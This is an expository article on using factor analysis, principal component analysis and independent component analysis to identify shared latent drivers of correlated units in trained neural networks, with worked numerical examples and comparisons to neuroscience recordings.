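# Identifying shared latent drivers among units in trained neural networks

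## Why units in a trained network are correlated

An artificial neural network is a program that computes many intermediate numbers to turn an input, such as an image or text, into an output. In a trained network, many of these numbers rise and fall together from one input to the next. Researchers use factor analysis and related statistical methods to try to explain this common movement with a few hidden, or latent, variables that many of the numbers share. Finding such variables doesn't establish that they correspond to anything in the network or its input, which is harder to determine.

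A unit is one scalar component of the network's internal state, and its activation is its value on a given input. To compute each layer of units, the network multiplies the previous layer's activations a by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, which gives the pre-activations h = Wa + b. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each pre-activation separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) treats training as large-scale curve fitting, in which an algorithm adjusts the parameters W and b to minimize a cost function that measures error over a set of examples.

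The covariance of two units in a trained network is the average, over many inputs, of the product of their activations' deviations from their means. It is positive if the two units tend to exceed their means on the same inputs and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. For a whole layer with activation vector h, the covariance matrix Cov(h) has the units' variances on the diagonal and the covariances of all pairs off the diagonal.

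### Where the correlation comes from

Two units may correlate because both receive input from the same earlier unit. They may also respond to different properties that occur together in the data, as snow and skis do in photographs, or one unit may feed the other. Neuroscientists use much the same list for brain cells. *Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity and Random Inputs Shape Interspike Interval Regularity* lists four causes: common inputs, correlated inputs from separate sources, direct connections, and similarity in the cells' own properties.

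Co-occurring properties are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a wiring diagram. Gardella, Marre and Mora (2018), in *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations*, a review of statistical models of brain recordings, point out that features of a stimulus can correlate with one another and so induce further correlation downstream. A correlation between units therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network. In the snow-and-skis case, it would probably disappear on a set of shop catalogue pictures, even with the same weights.

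For the pre-activations of a single layer, the contributions of weights and data separate cleanly. The constant b shifts the means and drops out, so the deviation of h from its mean is W times the deviation of a from its mean. Multiplying that vector by its own transpose and averaging over inputs gives

Cov(h) = W Cov(a) Wᵀ,

which Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, use to carry means and covariances through a network layer by layer. For units i and j, the formula adds up Wᵢₖ Wⱼₗ Cov(aₖ, aₗ) over every pair of upstream units k and l. Terms with k = l come from upstream units that feed both i and j. Terms with k ≠ l come from different upstream units that already correlate with each other.

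Take three independent upstream units a1, a2 and a3, each with variance 1, and two units downstream:

h1 = a1 + a2
h2 = a2 + a3

h1 and h2 each have variance 2. Their covariance is 1, because only a2 appears in both sums. Their correlation is therefore 1 / (√2 · √2) = 0.5, even though there is no direct connection between them.

Shared input does not always make units correlated. If h1 = a1 + a2 and h2 = a1 − a2, the two units share both inputs, but their correlation is exactly zero because the contributions cancel. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) gives the general condition that, for uncorrelated inputs, two outputs are uncorrelated if their weight vectors are orthogonal. Strictly, both the example and this condition also require inputs of equal variance. Random vectors with many components are nearly orthogonal, so a network fed with uncorrelated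 inputs starts out with little correlation among the units of its first layer. Substantial correlation in a trained network must come from changes to the weights during training or from correlations already in the input.

The nonlinearity changes these numbers, but if the pre-activations are Gaussian (bell-curve), it cannot make uncorrelated units correlated. Under this assumption, Wright and colleagues derive the covariance after the nonlinearity as a sum of terms, each containing a power of ρ, the correlation before it. If ρ is zero, every term is zero. In the three-unit example with Gaussian inputs and zero means, the sum gives a correlation of about 0.43 after a ReLU, down from 0.5. Without the Gaussian assumption, a nonlinearity can create correlation. For example, a variable x that is symmetric around zero is uncorrelated with its absolute value, but the two are positively correlated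 after a ReLU.

### Confounding and intervention

In a different arrangement, h1 still has variance 2 but feeds the other unit, so that h2 = 0.5 h1 + e, where e is independent input from elsewhere with variance 1.5. As before, h2 has variance 2, the covariance is 1, and the correlation is 0.5. If all the quantities are Gaussian with the same means, the two arrangements agree in every statistic computed from h1 and h2. The numbers are also the same if h2 feeds h1 instead.

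In the first arrangement, a2 is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither affects the other. *Identification of interacting neural populations* explains that if the confounder were held fixed, changing one variable would not change the other. Evidence that one variable causes another must include some reason to think confounding is very improbable. Researchers usually get this by assigning the values of the supposed cause at random.

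An intervention does this directly by setting a quantity from outside, overriding its normal causes, and measuring what changes. Raising h1 by one does not change h2 if their correlation came from a2, but raises h2 by 0.5 if h1 feeds h2. Raising a2 by one raises both units by one.

### What the architecture settles in advance

The architecture alone rules out direct interaction between many pairs of units. In a feedforward network, each unit is computed only from earlier layers, so two units in the same layer cannot act on each other. Any correlation between them comes from earlier layers or from the data. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) observed in *Layer Normalization* that when one layer's output changes, the summed inputs (pre-activations) of the next layer often shift together. This is particularly true of ReLU networks, because a ReLU's output can vary widely.

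Layer normalization makes units in the same layer depend on one another. For each example, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the summed inputs in a layer, subtracts μ from each input and divides by σ. Each unit then applies its own gain and bias. Because all the units share μ and σ, raising one input shifts and rescales the others. Before the gains and biases are applied, the normalized values sum to zero, so they cannot all rise together. If the H units in a layer have equal variances, the average correlation between pairs must be −1/(H − 1), which is −1 for two units and about −0.001 for a thousand. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and couples the units only through the scale. The softmax function, which turns a set of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, also makes every output depend on every input.

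In a wide layer the forced negative correlation is negligible, but the shared scale matters more. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that the shared scale makes each component of a language model affect almost every component downstream. They removed it from the GPT-2 models, older language models from OpenAI, by replacing σ with a fixed average in one place at a time and training briefly after each step. In the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in predicting the next token, rose by only about 0.03. A common estimate of a single component's direct contribution to the output treats σ as a constant. In the original small GPT-2 that estimate was off by about 49 percent of the true effect on average, and in the version without normalization it was exact. The coupling is evidently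 large enough to matter when tracing effects through the network, even though these models can work without it.

A unit can influence units only in later layers. A unit in the third layer, for example, may influence one in the sixth, usually along many paths through the layers between, while both also depend on units in the first and second. A correlation between the two can therefore reflect both shared input and the earlier unit's effect on the later one. The order of the layers rules out only an effect of the later unit on the earlier one.

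Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own activations back in. Ba and colleagues write the summed inputs at step t as W_hh times the activations at step t − 1, plus W_xh times the current input. Two units in the layer don't act on each other directly within a step, just as in a feedforward network, but each can affect the other at the next step through the weight in W_hh that connects them. Since activity often persists from step to step, this also affects correlations measured at a single moment. The feedback can also produce shared patterns of activity that didn't come from any outside source.

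### What "latent driver" can mean

Researchers use "shared latent driver" for three kinds of object. A factor is a hidden variable in a statistical model, and fitting the model is enough to produce one. An upstream activity pattern is a quantity the network computes as it runs, either the activation of one earlier unit or a weighted sum of several. A property of the input is a fact about the data, such as a sentence being in French. Upstream patterns and input properties can be shared drivers, meaning real causes that influence several units at once, while a factor is at best an estimate of such a cause.

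The examples above show how a factor can exist without a driver behind it. A one-factor model in which h1 and h2 each have a loading of 1 and a unique variance of 1 exactly reproduces their variances of 2 and covariance of 1. The model fits equally well in the arrangement with a2, where the factor matches a real upstream unit, and in the arrangement where h1 feeds h2 and there is no a2.

An input property can also make units correlate when no single upstream pattern represents it. For example, French text contains certain accented letters and short words. Separate detectors for these would activate together on French sentences even if the network had no unit or direction for French. Intervening on the input by translating the sentence would then change the activations of all the detectors, but a search for a single internal cause would fail.

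A latent-variable model's good fit is, on its own, weak evidence that units share latent drivers. Gardella and colleagues discuss the restricted Boltzmann machine, a model in which observed on-off units have no direct links to each other and correlate only through hidden on-off units. With enough hidden units, it can approximate any distribution over binary data arbitrarily closely, including distributions whose correlations come entirely from direct interactions between the observed units. Gardella and colleagues therefore warn that latent variables need not correspond to anything that exists.

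### Shared input can have many dimensions

Methods that look for a few factors assume that the common movement of many units has few dimensions. But units can share inputs even when no small set of factors summarizes them. The three-unit example extends to a chain of 100 units, each the sum of two neighbouring units from a set of 101 independent upstream units, so h1 = a1 + a2, h2 = a2 + a3, and so on. Each unit has a correlation of 0.5 with its immediate neighbours, but the best single direction through the space of the 100 units captures less than 2 percent of their total variance, and the best ten together capture just under 20 percent.

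In a contrasting network, 100 units each add one private input to a single common input, and all the inputs have variance 1. Neighbours again have a correlation of 0.5, but so does every other pair. One direction captures about half of the total variance, and a single factor accounts for all the covariances. Recording only two neighbouring units would give the same correlation in both networks.

Models of brain circuits routinely include the many-dimensional case. *Interpretation of Correlated Neural Variability from Models of Feed-Forward and Recurrent Circuits* (2017) uses a two-layer network in which N output neurons receive input from N independent input neurons. Low dimensionality appears if the weights of many units align, or if a few upstream patterns vary far more than the rest. Either can happen in a trained network, but whether it does has to be measured.

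### How a brain recording differs

Much of the theory of correlated units comes from neuroscience. A brain cell responds differently each time the same stimulus appears, so neuroscientists split the correlation between two cells into signal correlation, which repeats from trial to trial, and noise correlation, which remains in the variation between trials. According to *Incremental Mutual Information*, signal correlation reflects both correlation in the stimulus and similarity in the stimuli the cells respond to most strongly. A trained network without random steps always gives the same activations for the same input, so its noise correlations are zero and any correlation a factor model finds in it is signal correlation.

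Unrecorded neurons are a bigger source of error. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, describe the "common input" problem, in which estimates of connectivity are highly biased if they ignore input from unrecorded neurons. The problem arises because available techniques can record only a small fraction of a network at once with enough precision in time. A hidden neuron that drives two recorded neurons can make their activity look as if a synapse connects them, and so can a strong chain that runs from one to the other through a hidden neuron. *Circumstantial evidence and explanatory models for synapses in large-scale spike recordings* (2023) describes such mistakes as relatively unlikely on average but possible in specific cases.

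Interventions in the brain are also less precise. Light can activate neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein, but *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) cautions that wide illumination usually activates several cells together, and any of them may have caused the response. Khoury, Ferrone and Runyan (2025), in *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex*, avoided this by stimulating single neurons in mice, with at least 100 repeats. They compared each target's measured influence on surrounding cells with the pair's noise correlation when the target was not being stimulated. For cells within 125 micrometres (excluding one class of inhibitory neurons), the correlation between the two measures was 0.17 in auditory cortex and 0.15 in parietal cortex. For more distant cells it was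 about 0.01. Measurement noise must have lowered these figures somewhat, but they are still too low for correlation to be a reliable guide to influence. Even single-cell stimulation measures only the net effect over all paths and generally does not identify the synaptic route.

Artificial networks do not present these obstacles. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that an experimenter can observe every activation and connection at once and change any of them, and so cannot blame an unrecorded region for whatever an analysis fails to explain. Hidden causes become a problem again if an analyst chooses to fit a factor model to one layer and ignore the rest. Statistical summaries can still be useful when the whole network is accessible. Lindsay argues that a full list of weights and activations does not explain how a network works,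 and that it is reasonable to look for a more compressed description. A few shared factors would be one such description, and an experimenter can inspect the network to check whether they correspond to anything in it.

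## How factor analysis recovers shared factors

*Algebraic Factor Analysis* (Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant, 2008) traces factor analysis to Charles Spearman, who in the early twentieth century wanted to explain correlated exam results by a single concept of intelligence. When researchers apply the method to a neural network, units correspond to exams and inputs to pupils.

### The model and the covariance it implies

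For a layer of p units, the model with k factors is

x = μ + Wz + ε.

Here x is the vector of activations on one input, and μ is the vector of mean activations. The vector z contains the values of the k factors on that input, where k is usually much smaller than p. W now stands for the matrix of loadings, not the network's weights, and has one row per unit and one column per factor. The last term, ε, adds a separate quantity to each unit's activation.

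The factors are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The entries of ε are also Gaussian with mean 0, and they are independent of the factors and of each other. Their covariance matrix Ψ is therefore diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the units' unique variances ψ₁, …, ψₚ.

The covariance of x follows from multiplying the deviation Wz + ε by its own transpose, which gives four terms:

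WzzᵀWᵀ + Wzεᵀ + εzᵀWᵀ + εεᵀ.

Averaged over inputs, zzᵀ becomes the identity matrix, the two middle terms vanish because z and ε are independent, and εεᵀ becomes Ψ. So

Cov(x) = WWᵀ + Ψ.

Since Ψ is zero off the diagonal, every covariance between two different units comes from WWᵀ. In *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) call the diagonal form of Ψ one of the method's key assumptions, which is that the units are independent once the factors are known. A layer satisfies this assumption exactly if each unit adds up a few common upstream inputs and one private input.

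The diagonal of WWᵀ gives the variance that each unit owes to the factors. Dividing it by the unit's total variance gives the share explained,

(WWᵀ)ᵢᵢ / ((WWᵀ)ᵢᵢ + ψᵢ),

which Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, average over all units to measure how much of a population's activity is shared.

### Four units and one factor

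Take four units, each standardized to variance 1, that depend on one factor with loadings 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The factor explains 81, 64, 49 and 36 percent of their variances, and the unique variances are 0.19, 0.36, 0.51 and 0.64. The correlation of any two units is the product of their loadings:

- r12 = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- r13 = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- r14 = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- r23 = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
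- r24 = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- r34 = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

The four units split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same number each time:

r12 r34 = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
r13 r24 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
r14 r23 = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

Each product contains all four loadings once, so it equals 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3024. The differences between these products are called tetrads, and Drton and colleagues note that all three are zero for any covariance matrix that a one-factor model can produce. They propose testing a model's fit by dividing the sample value of such a quantity by its estimated standard deviation. If units 3 and 4 also shared an influence that units 1 and 2 lacked, r34 might rise to 0.6. The first product would then be 0.432 while the other two stayed at 0.3024, and no single factor could reproduce the six correlations.

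The loadings can also be calculated directly from the correlations. For the first unit, r12 r13 / r23 = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of its loading, 0.9. This calculation needs at least three units, because two units provide only one covariance, which isn't enough to determine two loadings. For the earlier pair h1 and h2, loadings of 1.25 and 0.8 with unique variances of 0.4375 and 1.36 fit just as well as loadings of 1 and 1.

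### Fitting the model to activations

Correlations computed from real activations contain sampling error, so the products never agree exactly and researchers estimate all the parameters together. They run the network on n inputs and record the activations in a data matrix with a row per input and a column per unit. They then subtract each column's mean, multiply the transpose of the matrix by the matrix, and divide by n to get the sample covariance matrix S, which is all the fit uses from the data.

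The usual criterion is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the W and Ψ that make the recorded activations most probable. If C = WWᵀ + Ψ, the log-likelihood is

−(n/2) [p log 2π + log det C + tr(C⁻¹S)],

where det is the determinant and tr the sum of the diagonal entries. No formula gives the maximum directly, so the fitting has to proceed in rounds. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the factors from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from those factors.

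The first step uses the fact that, in the model, activations and factors are jointly Gaussian. Given an input's activations, the expected value of the factors, or posterior mean, is a linear function of them:

E[z | x] = β(x − μ), with β = Wᵀ(WWᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹.

Some uncertainty about the factors remains, with covariance I − βW. In the second step, the algorithm regresses the units on the estimated factors, with an allowance for that uncertainty, and assigns each unit's leftover variance to Ψ. Written in terms of S, the updates that Ghahramani and Hinton derive are

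W_new = Sβᵀ (I − βW + βSβᵀ)⁻¹
Ψ_new = diag(S − W_new βS),

where diag sets everything off the diagonal to zero.

For the four-unit example, suppose the algorithm starts from loadings of 0.5 and unique variances of 0.75 for every unit. Each entry of β is then 0.286. One round changes the loadings to 0.63, 0.61, 0.57 and 0.54, and the unique variances to 0.48, 0.52, 0.57 and 0.63. The units are already in the right order by loading. Further rounds bring the loadings to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

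At that point the estimated factor for an input is 0.55 times the first unit's standardized activation, plus 0.26, 0.16 and 0.11 times the others. The first unit's loading is only one and a half times the fourth's, but its weight is five times as large because it also has much less unique variance. Even with the correct parameters, the estimate's correlation with the true factor is 0.94. Factor scores are always estimates, and they can be poor when there are few units or the loadings are low.

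Inverting the p × p matrix in β takes a lot of computation when the layer is wide. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), which fits factor models to language-model activations, uses the equivalent form β = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹. This form requires inverting only a k × k matrix and Ψ, which is trivial to invert because it is diagonal. The study also replaces EM with gradient descent on batches, which suits its training set of 100 million activations.

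None of these procedures is certain to find the best fit, because the likelihood can have several local maxima. According to *Algebraic approach to maximum likelihood factor analysis* (2024), the results of both EM and R's standard factor analysis routine depend on the starting values, although neither produces negative unique variances. A careful analyst therefore repeats the fit from several starting points and checks that the likelihoods agree.

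### Why principal component analysis gives a different answer

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a more common way than factor analysis to summarize activations by a few directions. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix S, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue. According to *Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (Tipping and Bishop, 1999), the fundamental difference between the methods is that PCA effectively treats variance and covariance identically, while factor analysis attributes part of each unit's variance to that unit alone.

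In the four-unit example, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 2.69 and captures 67 percent of the total variance, although only 57.5 percent is shared among the units. Scaled to be comparable with loadings, its coefficients are 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73. The weakest unit gets a coefficient of 0.73 instead of 0.6 because the component absorbs some of that unit's unique variance. The component implies a correlation of 0.58 between units 3 and 4, compared with the true correlation of 0.42.

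The first principal component can also miss the shared factor. Suppose there is a fifth unit, independent of the other four, with variance 9. Because this exceeds the variance of the other units' first component, the fifth unit alone becomes the first principal component, with 69 percent of the total variance. A one-factor model gives the fifth unit a loading of 0 and a unique variance of 9, and leaves the other loadings unchanged. Standardizing all five units before PCA would make the shared component first again, but the second component would be the fifth unit alone, which shares no variance with the others.

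Williamson and colleagues make the same point with a population of independent neurons. As they add neurons, PCA needs more dimensions, while the number of shared dimensions stays at zero.

Tipping and Bishop show that PCA finds the same subspace as maximum-likelihood factor analysis when the factor model assumes equal unique variances. The two methods' estimates also get closer when many units share a factor. In the earlier network of 100 units with one common input, the first principal component overstates the shared part by only half a percentage point. The choice of method matters most for small groups of units and for units with very different unique variances.

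Tipping and Bishop also compare how factor analysis and principal component analysis respond to rescaling and rotating the measurement axes. Multiplying one unit's activation by ten multiplies its loadings by ten in factor analysis, but can change the principal components completely. When the axes are rotated, the principal components rotate with the data, but factor analysis can give a different answer because it assumes that the private variation belongs to individual units. This assumption is natural for neurons that each pass through their own activation function. It is harder to justify for the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, because no activation function acts on its coordinates one by one. Shafran and colleagues fit their models to the residual stream.

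### Rotation ambiguity

Even a perfect fit does not determine the individual factors if there are two or more. For any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation or reflection with QQᵀ = I,

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

The loadings WQ therefore imply the same covariance as W. Under the Gaussian assumption, the means and covariances determine the distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish WQ from W.

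Suppose three units load 0.8 on one factor, which tracks whether a text is French, and three others load 0.8 on a second, which tracks whether it contains numbers. Units in the same group then have a correlation of 0.64, and units in different groups are uncorrelated. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees produces a first factor on which all six units load 0.57, and a second on which the first three load 0.57 and the others −0.57. An analyst who saw only the rotated solution might describe a general "activity" factor and a contrast between French and numbers. Both solutions predict the same correlations, but neither rotated factor matches one of the two drivers. When there is a single factor, only its sign is arbitrary.

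The ambiguity is wider if the real drivers correlate with each other, as snow and skis do. If the drivers have covariance matrix Φ, the shared covariance is WΦWᵀ, which equals (WΦ^½)(WΦ^½)ᵀ. A model with independent factors and loadings WΦ^½ therefore fits the data equally well, but its factors cannot match the real drivers, because those are correlated.

Rotating the factors does not change the subspace spanned by the columns of W, or the matrices WWᵀ and Ψ. It also does not change the share of each unit's variance that the factors explain, or the estimated shared part of the unit's activation on any input. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace as the meaningful object and do not expect a single loading vector to correspond to a concept. Other researchers choose particular axes by adding an assumption, for example that each factor affects few units.

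The subspace is enough to test a candidate driver. If an upstream unit is a shared driver of a linear layer and the fitted model is correct, the vector of its effects on the units must lie in the subspace. With 10 factors and 100 units, however, an average of 10 percent of a random vector's squared length also lies in the subspace, so a partial match is weak evidence unless it clearly exceeds 10 percent.

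### How many factors to fit

Adding a factor never worsens the best fit to the training data, so analysts usually choose the number of factors, k, by held-out likelihood. *Population activity structure of excitatory and inhibitory neurons* divides the recordings into four parts, fits models with different values of k to three of them, and calculates the likelihood of the fourth. It repeats this with each part held out and selects the k with the highest likelihood. Spurious factors fit chance patterns in the training data, so they tend to lower the likelihood of the held-out data.

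Tipping and Bishop illustrate the trade-off with a virus dataset of 38 examples and 18 variables, using their version of the model, which assumes equal unique variances. The estimated prediction error, measured as negative log-likelihood per example, was 16.8 with one factor, 14.8 with two and 15.6 with three. It was 3,193.5 with an unrestricted covariance matrix, which has 171 parameters.

The number of factors is harder to choose when data are plentiful. In simulations, Williamson and colleagues found that the held-out likelihood rose with the number of factors, k, and then flattened, so its peak fell at very different values of k from run to run. They therefore chose the k with the highest likelihood, then counted only the dimensions needed to explain 95 percent of the shared variance. In recordings from monkey visual cortex, even this count rose as they added neurons or recording time,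 while the average share of variance explained stayed stable. A single dimension accounted for over 60 percent of the shared variance.

A language model can supply almost unlimited activations, so there too, even tiny real correlations are likely to get their own factors eventually. Text also complicates the held-out test, because neighbouring tokens (the words or word fragments that the model processes) share much of their context. A random split would put near-copies of the training data in the held-out set, and holding out whole documents avoids this.

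Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, keeps only the factors or components whose eigenvalues exceed those of random data of the same size. Horn devised it to correct an older rule, which keeps every component of the correlation matrix with an eigenvalue above 1. For 100 independent units, every true eigenvalue is exactly 1, but in a sample of 400 inputs the largest will be about 2.25 by chance, and the old rule would keep dozens of meaningless components. With 100,000 inputs, the largest chance eigenvalue is only about 1.06. Parallel analysis then keeps almost every real factor, however small, so the analyst still has to decide which ones are large enough to matter.

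### The counting limit

The number of units also limits how many factors the data can support. A covariance matrix for p units has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries. A model with k factors has pk loadings and p unique variances, but k(k − 1)/2 of these only describe the rotation, so the effective number of parameters is p + pk − k(k − 1)/2.

For four units, the covariance matrix has 10 distinct entries. A one-factor model uses 8 parameters, so it imposes two equations on the covariances. These are equivalent to the three tetrad conditions, because any two of those imply the third. A two-factor model would use 11 parameters. Drton and colleagues show that, for four units, it imposes no equations on the covariances, only some inequalities, so a good fit would be almost no evidence for it. With five units, a two-factor model leaves one equation to test.

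Requiring that the parameters not outnumber the entries gives the Ledermann bound,

k ≤ (2p + 1 − √(8p + 1)) / 2,

which allows one factor for four units, two for five and three for six. According to *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020), the unique variances are almost surely unique when k is strictly below the bound. "Almost surely" allows for exceptional loadings. An older sufficient condition covers specific cases: after the removal of any one unit, the remaining loadings must contain two separate groups of rows, each of rank k. *Multi-Channel Factor Analysis* (2024) notes that typical loadings satisfy this when there are fewer than half as many factors as units.

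The bound hardly restricts a wide layer, since it permits 955 factors for 1,000 units. Ciccone and Ferrante (2017) point out in *Factor Models with Real Data* that even if the data come from a model with few factors, almost any sampling error produces a covariance matrix that no such model matches exactly. An exact decomposition would then need nearly as many factors as there are units, so the analyst has to accept an approximate fit.

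The bound also does not hold for every covariance matrix. In the earlier chain of 100 units, each the sum of two neighbouring upstream units, only neighbours have nonzero covariances. Subtracting from the diagonal of such a matrix cannot reduce its rank below 99, so an exact factor model of the chain needs 99 factors, more than the 86 that the bound allows.

Even with few factors, the unique variances may not be identifiable if each factor affects few units. In *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, Hosszejni and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2022) give the example of a factor that loads on just one of three units, so its contribution can't be distinguished from that unit's unique variance. They prove that, for typical values of the nonzero loadings, the unique variances are uniquely determined if every set of q factors together affects at least 2q + 1 units.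 This condition requires each factor to affect at least three units, each pair of factors to affect at least five between them, and so on.

The same confusion makes it easy to count too many factors. Hosszejni and Frühwirth-Schnatter cite a 1950 result that any solution with k factors implies infinitely many solutions with more factors. For example, an analyst can turn part of one unit's unique variance into a new factor that affects only that unit. Such a factor explains no correlation between units, so it should not count as a shared driver.

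### How well the assumptions suit a trained network

In a network without random steps, ε represents the part of a unit's response to the inputs that the factors leave unexplained, rather than noise. In brain recordings, Williamson and colleagues can regard much of this unique part as irregular spiking, which later processing could average away. In an artificial network, a later unit can receive the unique part exactly, so a unit with little shared variance may still be important for the output. The split between shared and unique variance also depends on which units the analysis includes. Williamson and colleagues note that a neuron may vary together only with neurons they did not record, in which case recording those neurons would move some of its variance from unique to shared.

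The absence of noise can even rule out an exact fit. In many language models, some layers have four times as many units as there are entries in the vector that feeds them. The units' pre-activations are linear combinations of those entries, so their covariance matrix has a rank of at most a quarter of the number of units. But a factor model in which every unit has some unique variance always implies a covariance matrix of full rank, so the leftovers of different units in such a layer cannot all be independent, however many factors the model has.

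The Gaussian assumption also fails, most obviously after a ReLU, because many activations are then exactly zero. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) explains that factor analysis uses only second-order statistics (variances and covariances). The formula Cov(x) = WWᵀ + Ψ requires uncorrelated factors and leftovers, but not Gaussian ones, so skewed activations need not distort the loadings. However, the likelihood is no longer the true one, and the posterior mean becomes only the best linear estimate of the factors. The fit also doesn't use information in the skewness, which some other methods use to choose among rotations.

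A ReLU can leave the factor structure largely intact. If the four units of the example are Gaussian pre-activations with mean zero, the ReLU lowers r12 from 0.72 to 0.66 and r34 from 0.42 to 0.35. The three products of correlations drop to roughly 0.23 but still agree to within about 1 percent. One factor still describes the units well, with a loading of about 0.87 instead of 0.9 for the first unit and 0.54 instead of 0.6 for the last.

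In other arrangements the result is worse, because factor analysis needs two factors to describe one driver. Suppose a single driver z, Gaussian with mean zero, feeds six units. Three respond to ReLU(z), so they are active when z is positive, and three respond to ReLU(−z). Each unit also has some private variation. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have a correlation of −0.47, but a single factor would require the shared parts of the two groups to have a correlation of −1, so the analysis needs a second factor. Held-out likelihood would support the second factor, because it describes a real and repeatable pattern in the covariances.

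Whiteway, Socha and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this inflation with a simulation in *Characterizing the nonlinear structure of shared*. They generated the activity of 50 neurons from a nonlinear combination of four latent variables. A model closely related to factor analysis, with a linear map from latent variables to neurons, kept improving with more than four latent variables because the extra ones approximated the nonlinear interactions. A model that used a multi-layer network for the map captured most of the variance with four, but its latent variables were harder to interpret because each neuron depended on them through another neural network.

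Shafran and colleagues argue that language model activations cluster in regions with different patterns of variation, which a single set of linear factors cannot describe. They instead fit a separate linear factor model in each region, a method called a mixture of factor analyzers.

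## Fixing the axes by independence, sparsity or non-negativity

Because of the rotation ambiguity, factor analysis finds only the subspace that the factors span. Identifying individual factors requires further assumptions about the drivers, commonly that they are independent and non-Gaussian, that few are active on any one input, or that they only add to activations. Methods built on these assumptions all keep the linear form of factor analysis, so x, W and z again stand for the activations, the loadings and the factors.

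### Independent component analysis

*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces the method of that name (ICA) with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. In a network, the units correspond to the microphones and the drivers to the people talking.

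The ICA model, after subtracting the means, is x = Wz, where the entries of z, called sources, are independent and non-Gaussian. The basic version has as many sources as units and no variance unique to individual units. For wide layers, analysts usually reduce the dimension with PCA first. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that ICA after PCA amounts to a factor rotation.

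Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, because it means that the value of one source carries no information at all about another. Suppose two sources are each uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives them mean 0 and variance 1. A scatter plot of z1 against z2 fills a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

y1 = (z1 + z2)/√2
y2 = (z1 − z2)/√2.

These also have variance 1 and correlation 0, so factor analysis cannot distinguish them from the sources. But the plot is now a square standing on one corner. When y1 is at its maximum of √6, about 2.45, both sources are at their maximum and y2 is 0. When y1 is 0, y2 can be anywhere from −2.45 to 2.45. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, even though they are uncorrelated. With Gaussian sources, the plot would be a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

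The objective is to find the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, mixtures of independent sources tend to look more Gaussian than the sources themselves. One measure of how far a variable is from Gaussian is its kurtosis, which is the average fourth power minus 3 if the variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian, negative for flat distributions and positive for spiky ones with heavy tails. A uniform source has a kurtosis of −1.2. A mixture of the two sources at angle θ has a kurtosis of −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is −0.6 at 45 degrees and −1.2 at 0 and 90 degrees, where the mixture contains only one source.

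Kurtosis can fail to detect on-off drivers, such as whether a text is French. If 5 percent of inputs are French, the driver's excess kurtosis is about 15. If 21 percent are French, it is almost exactly zero, although the distribution is nothing like a Gaussian. A measure based on skewness would still detect the driver.

The usual algorithm is FastICA, which Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied to language-model neurons. It first whitens the data, meaning that it rescales and rotates them into a vector q with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Only a rotation then remains unknown. The algorithm starts from a random unit vector v and repeats the update

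v_new = E[q g(vᵀq)] − E[g′(vᵀq)] v,

where E is the average over inputs and g is the derivative of the chosen measure of non-Gaussianity. After each update it rescales v to length 1. It keeps the vectors for different sources at right angles, so that it doesn't find the same source twice.

For kurtosis, g(u) = u³. In the two-source example, each update cubes the weight of each source in the current estimate, up to a constant factor that the rescaling removes. An estimate 30 degrees away from the first source has weights of 0.87 and 0.5. The first update brings it to within 10.9 degrees, the second to within 0.4, and the third to within a ten-thousandth of a degree.

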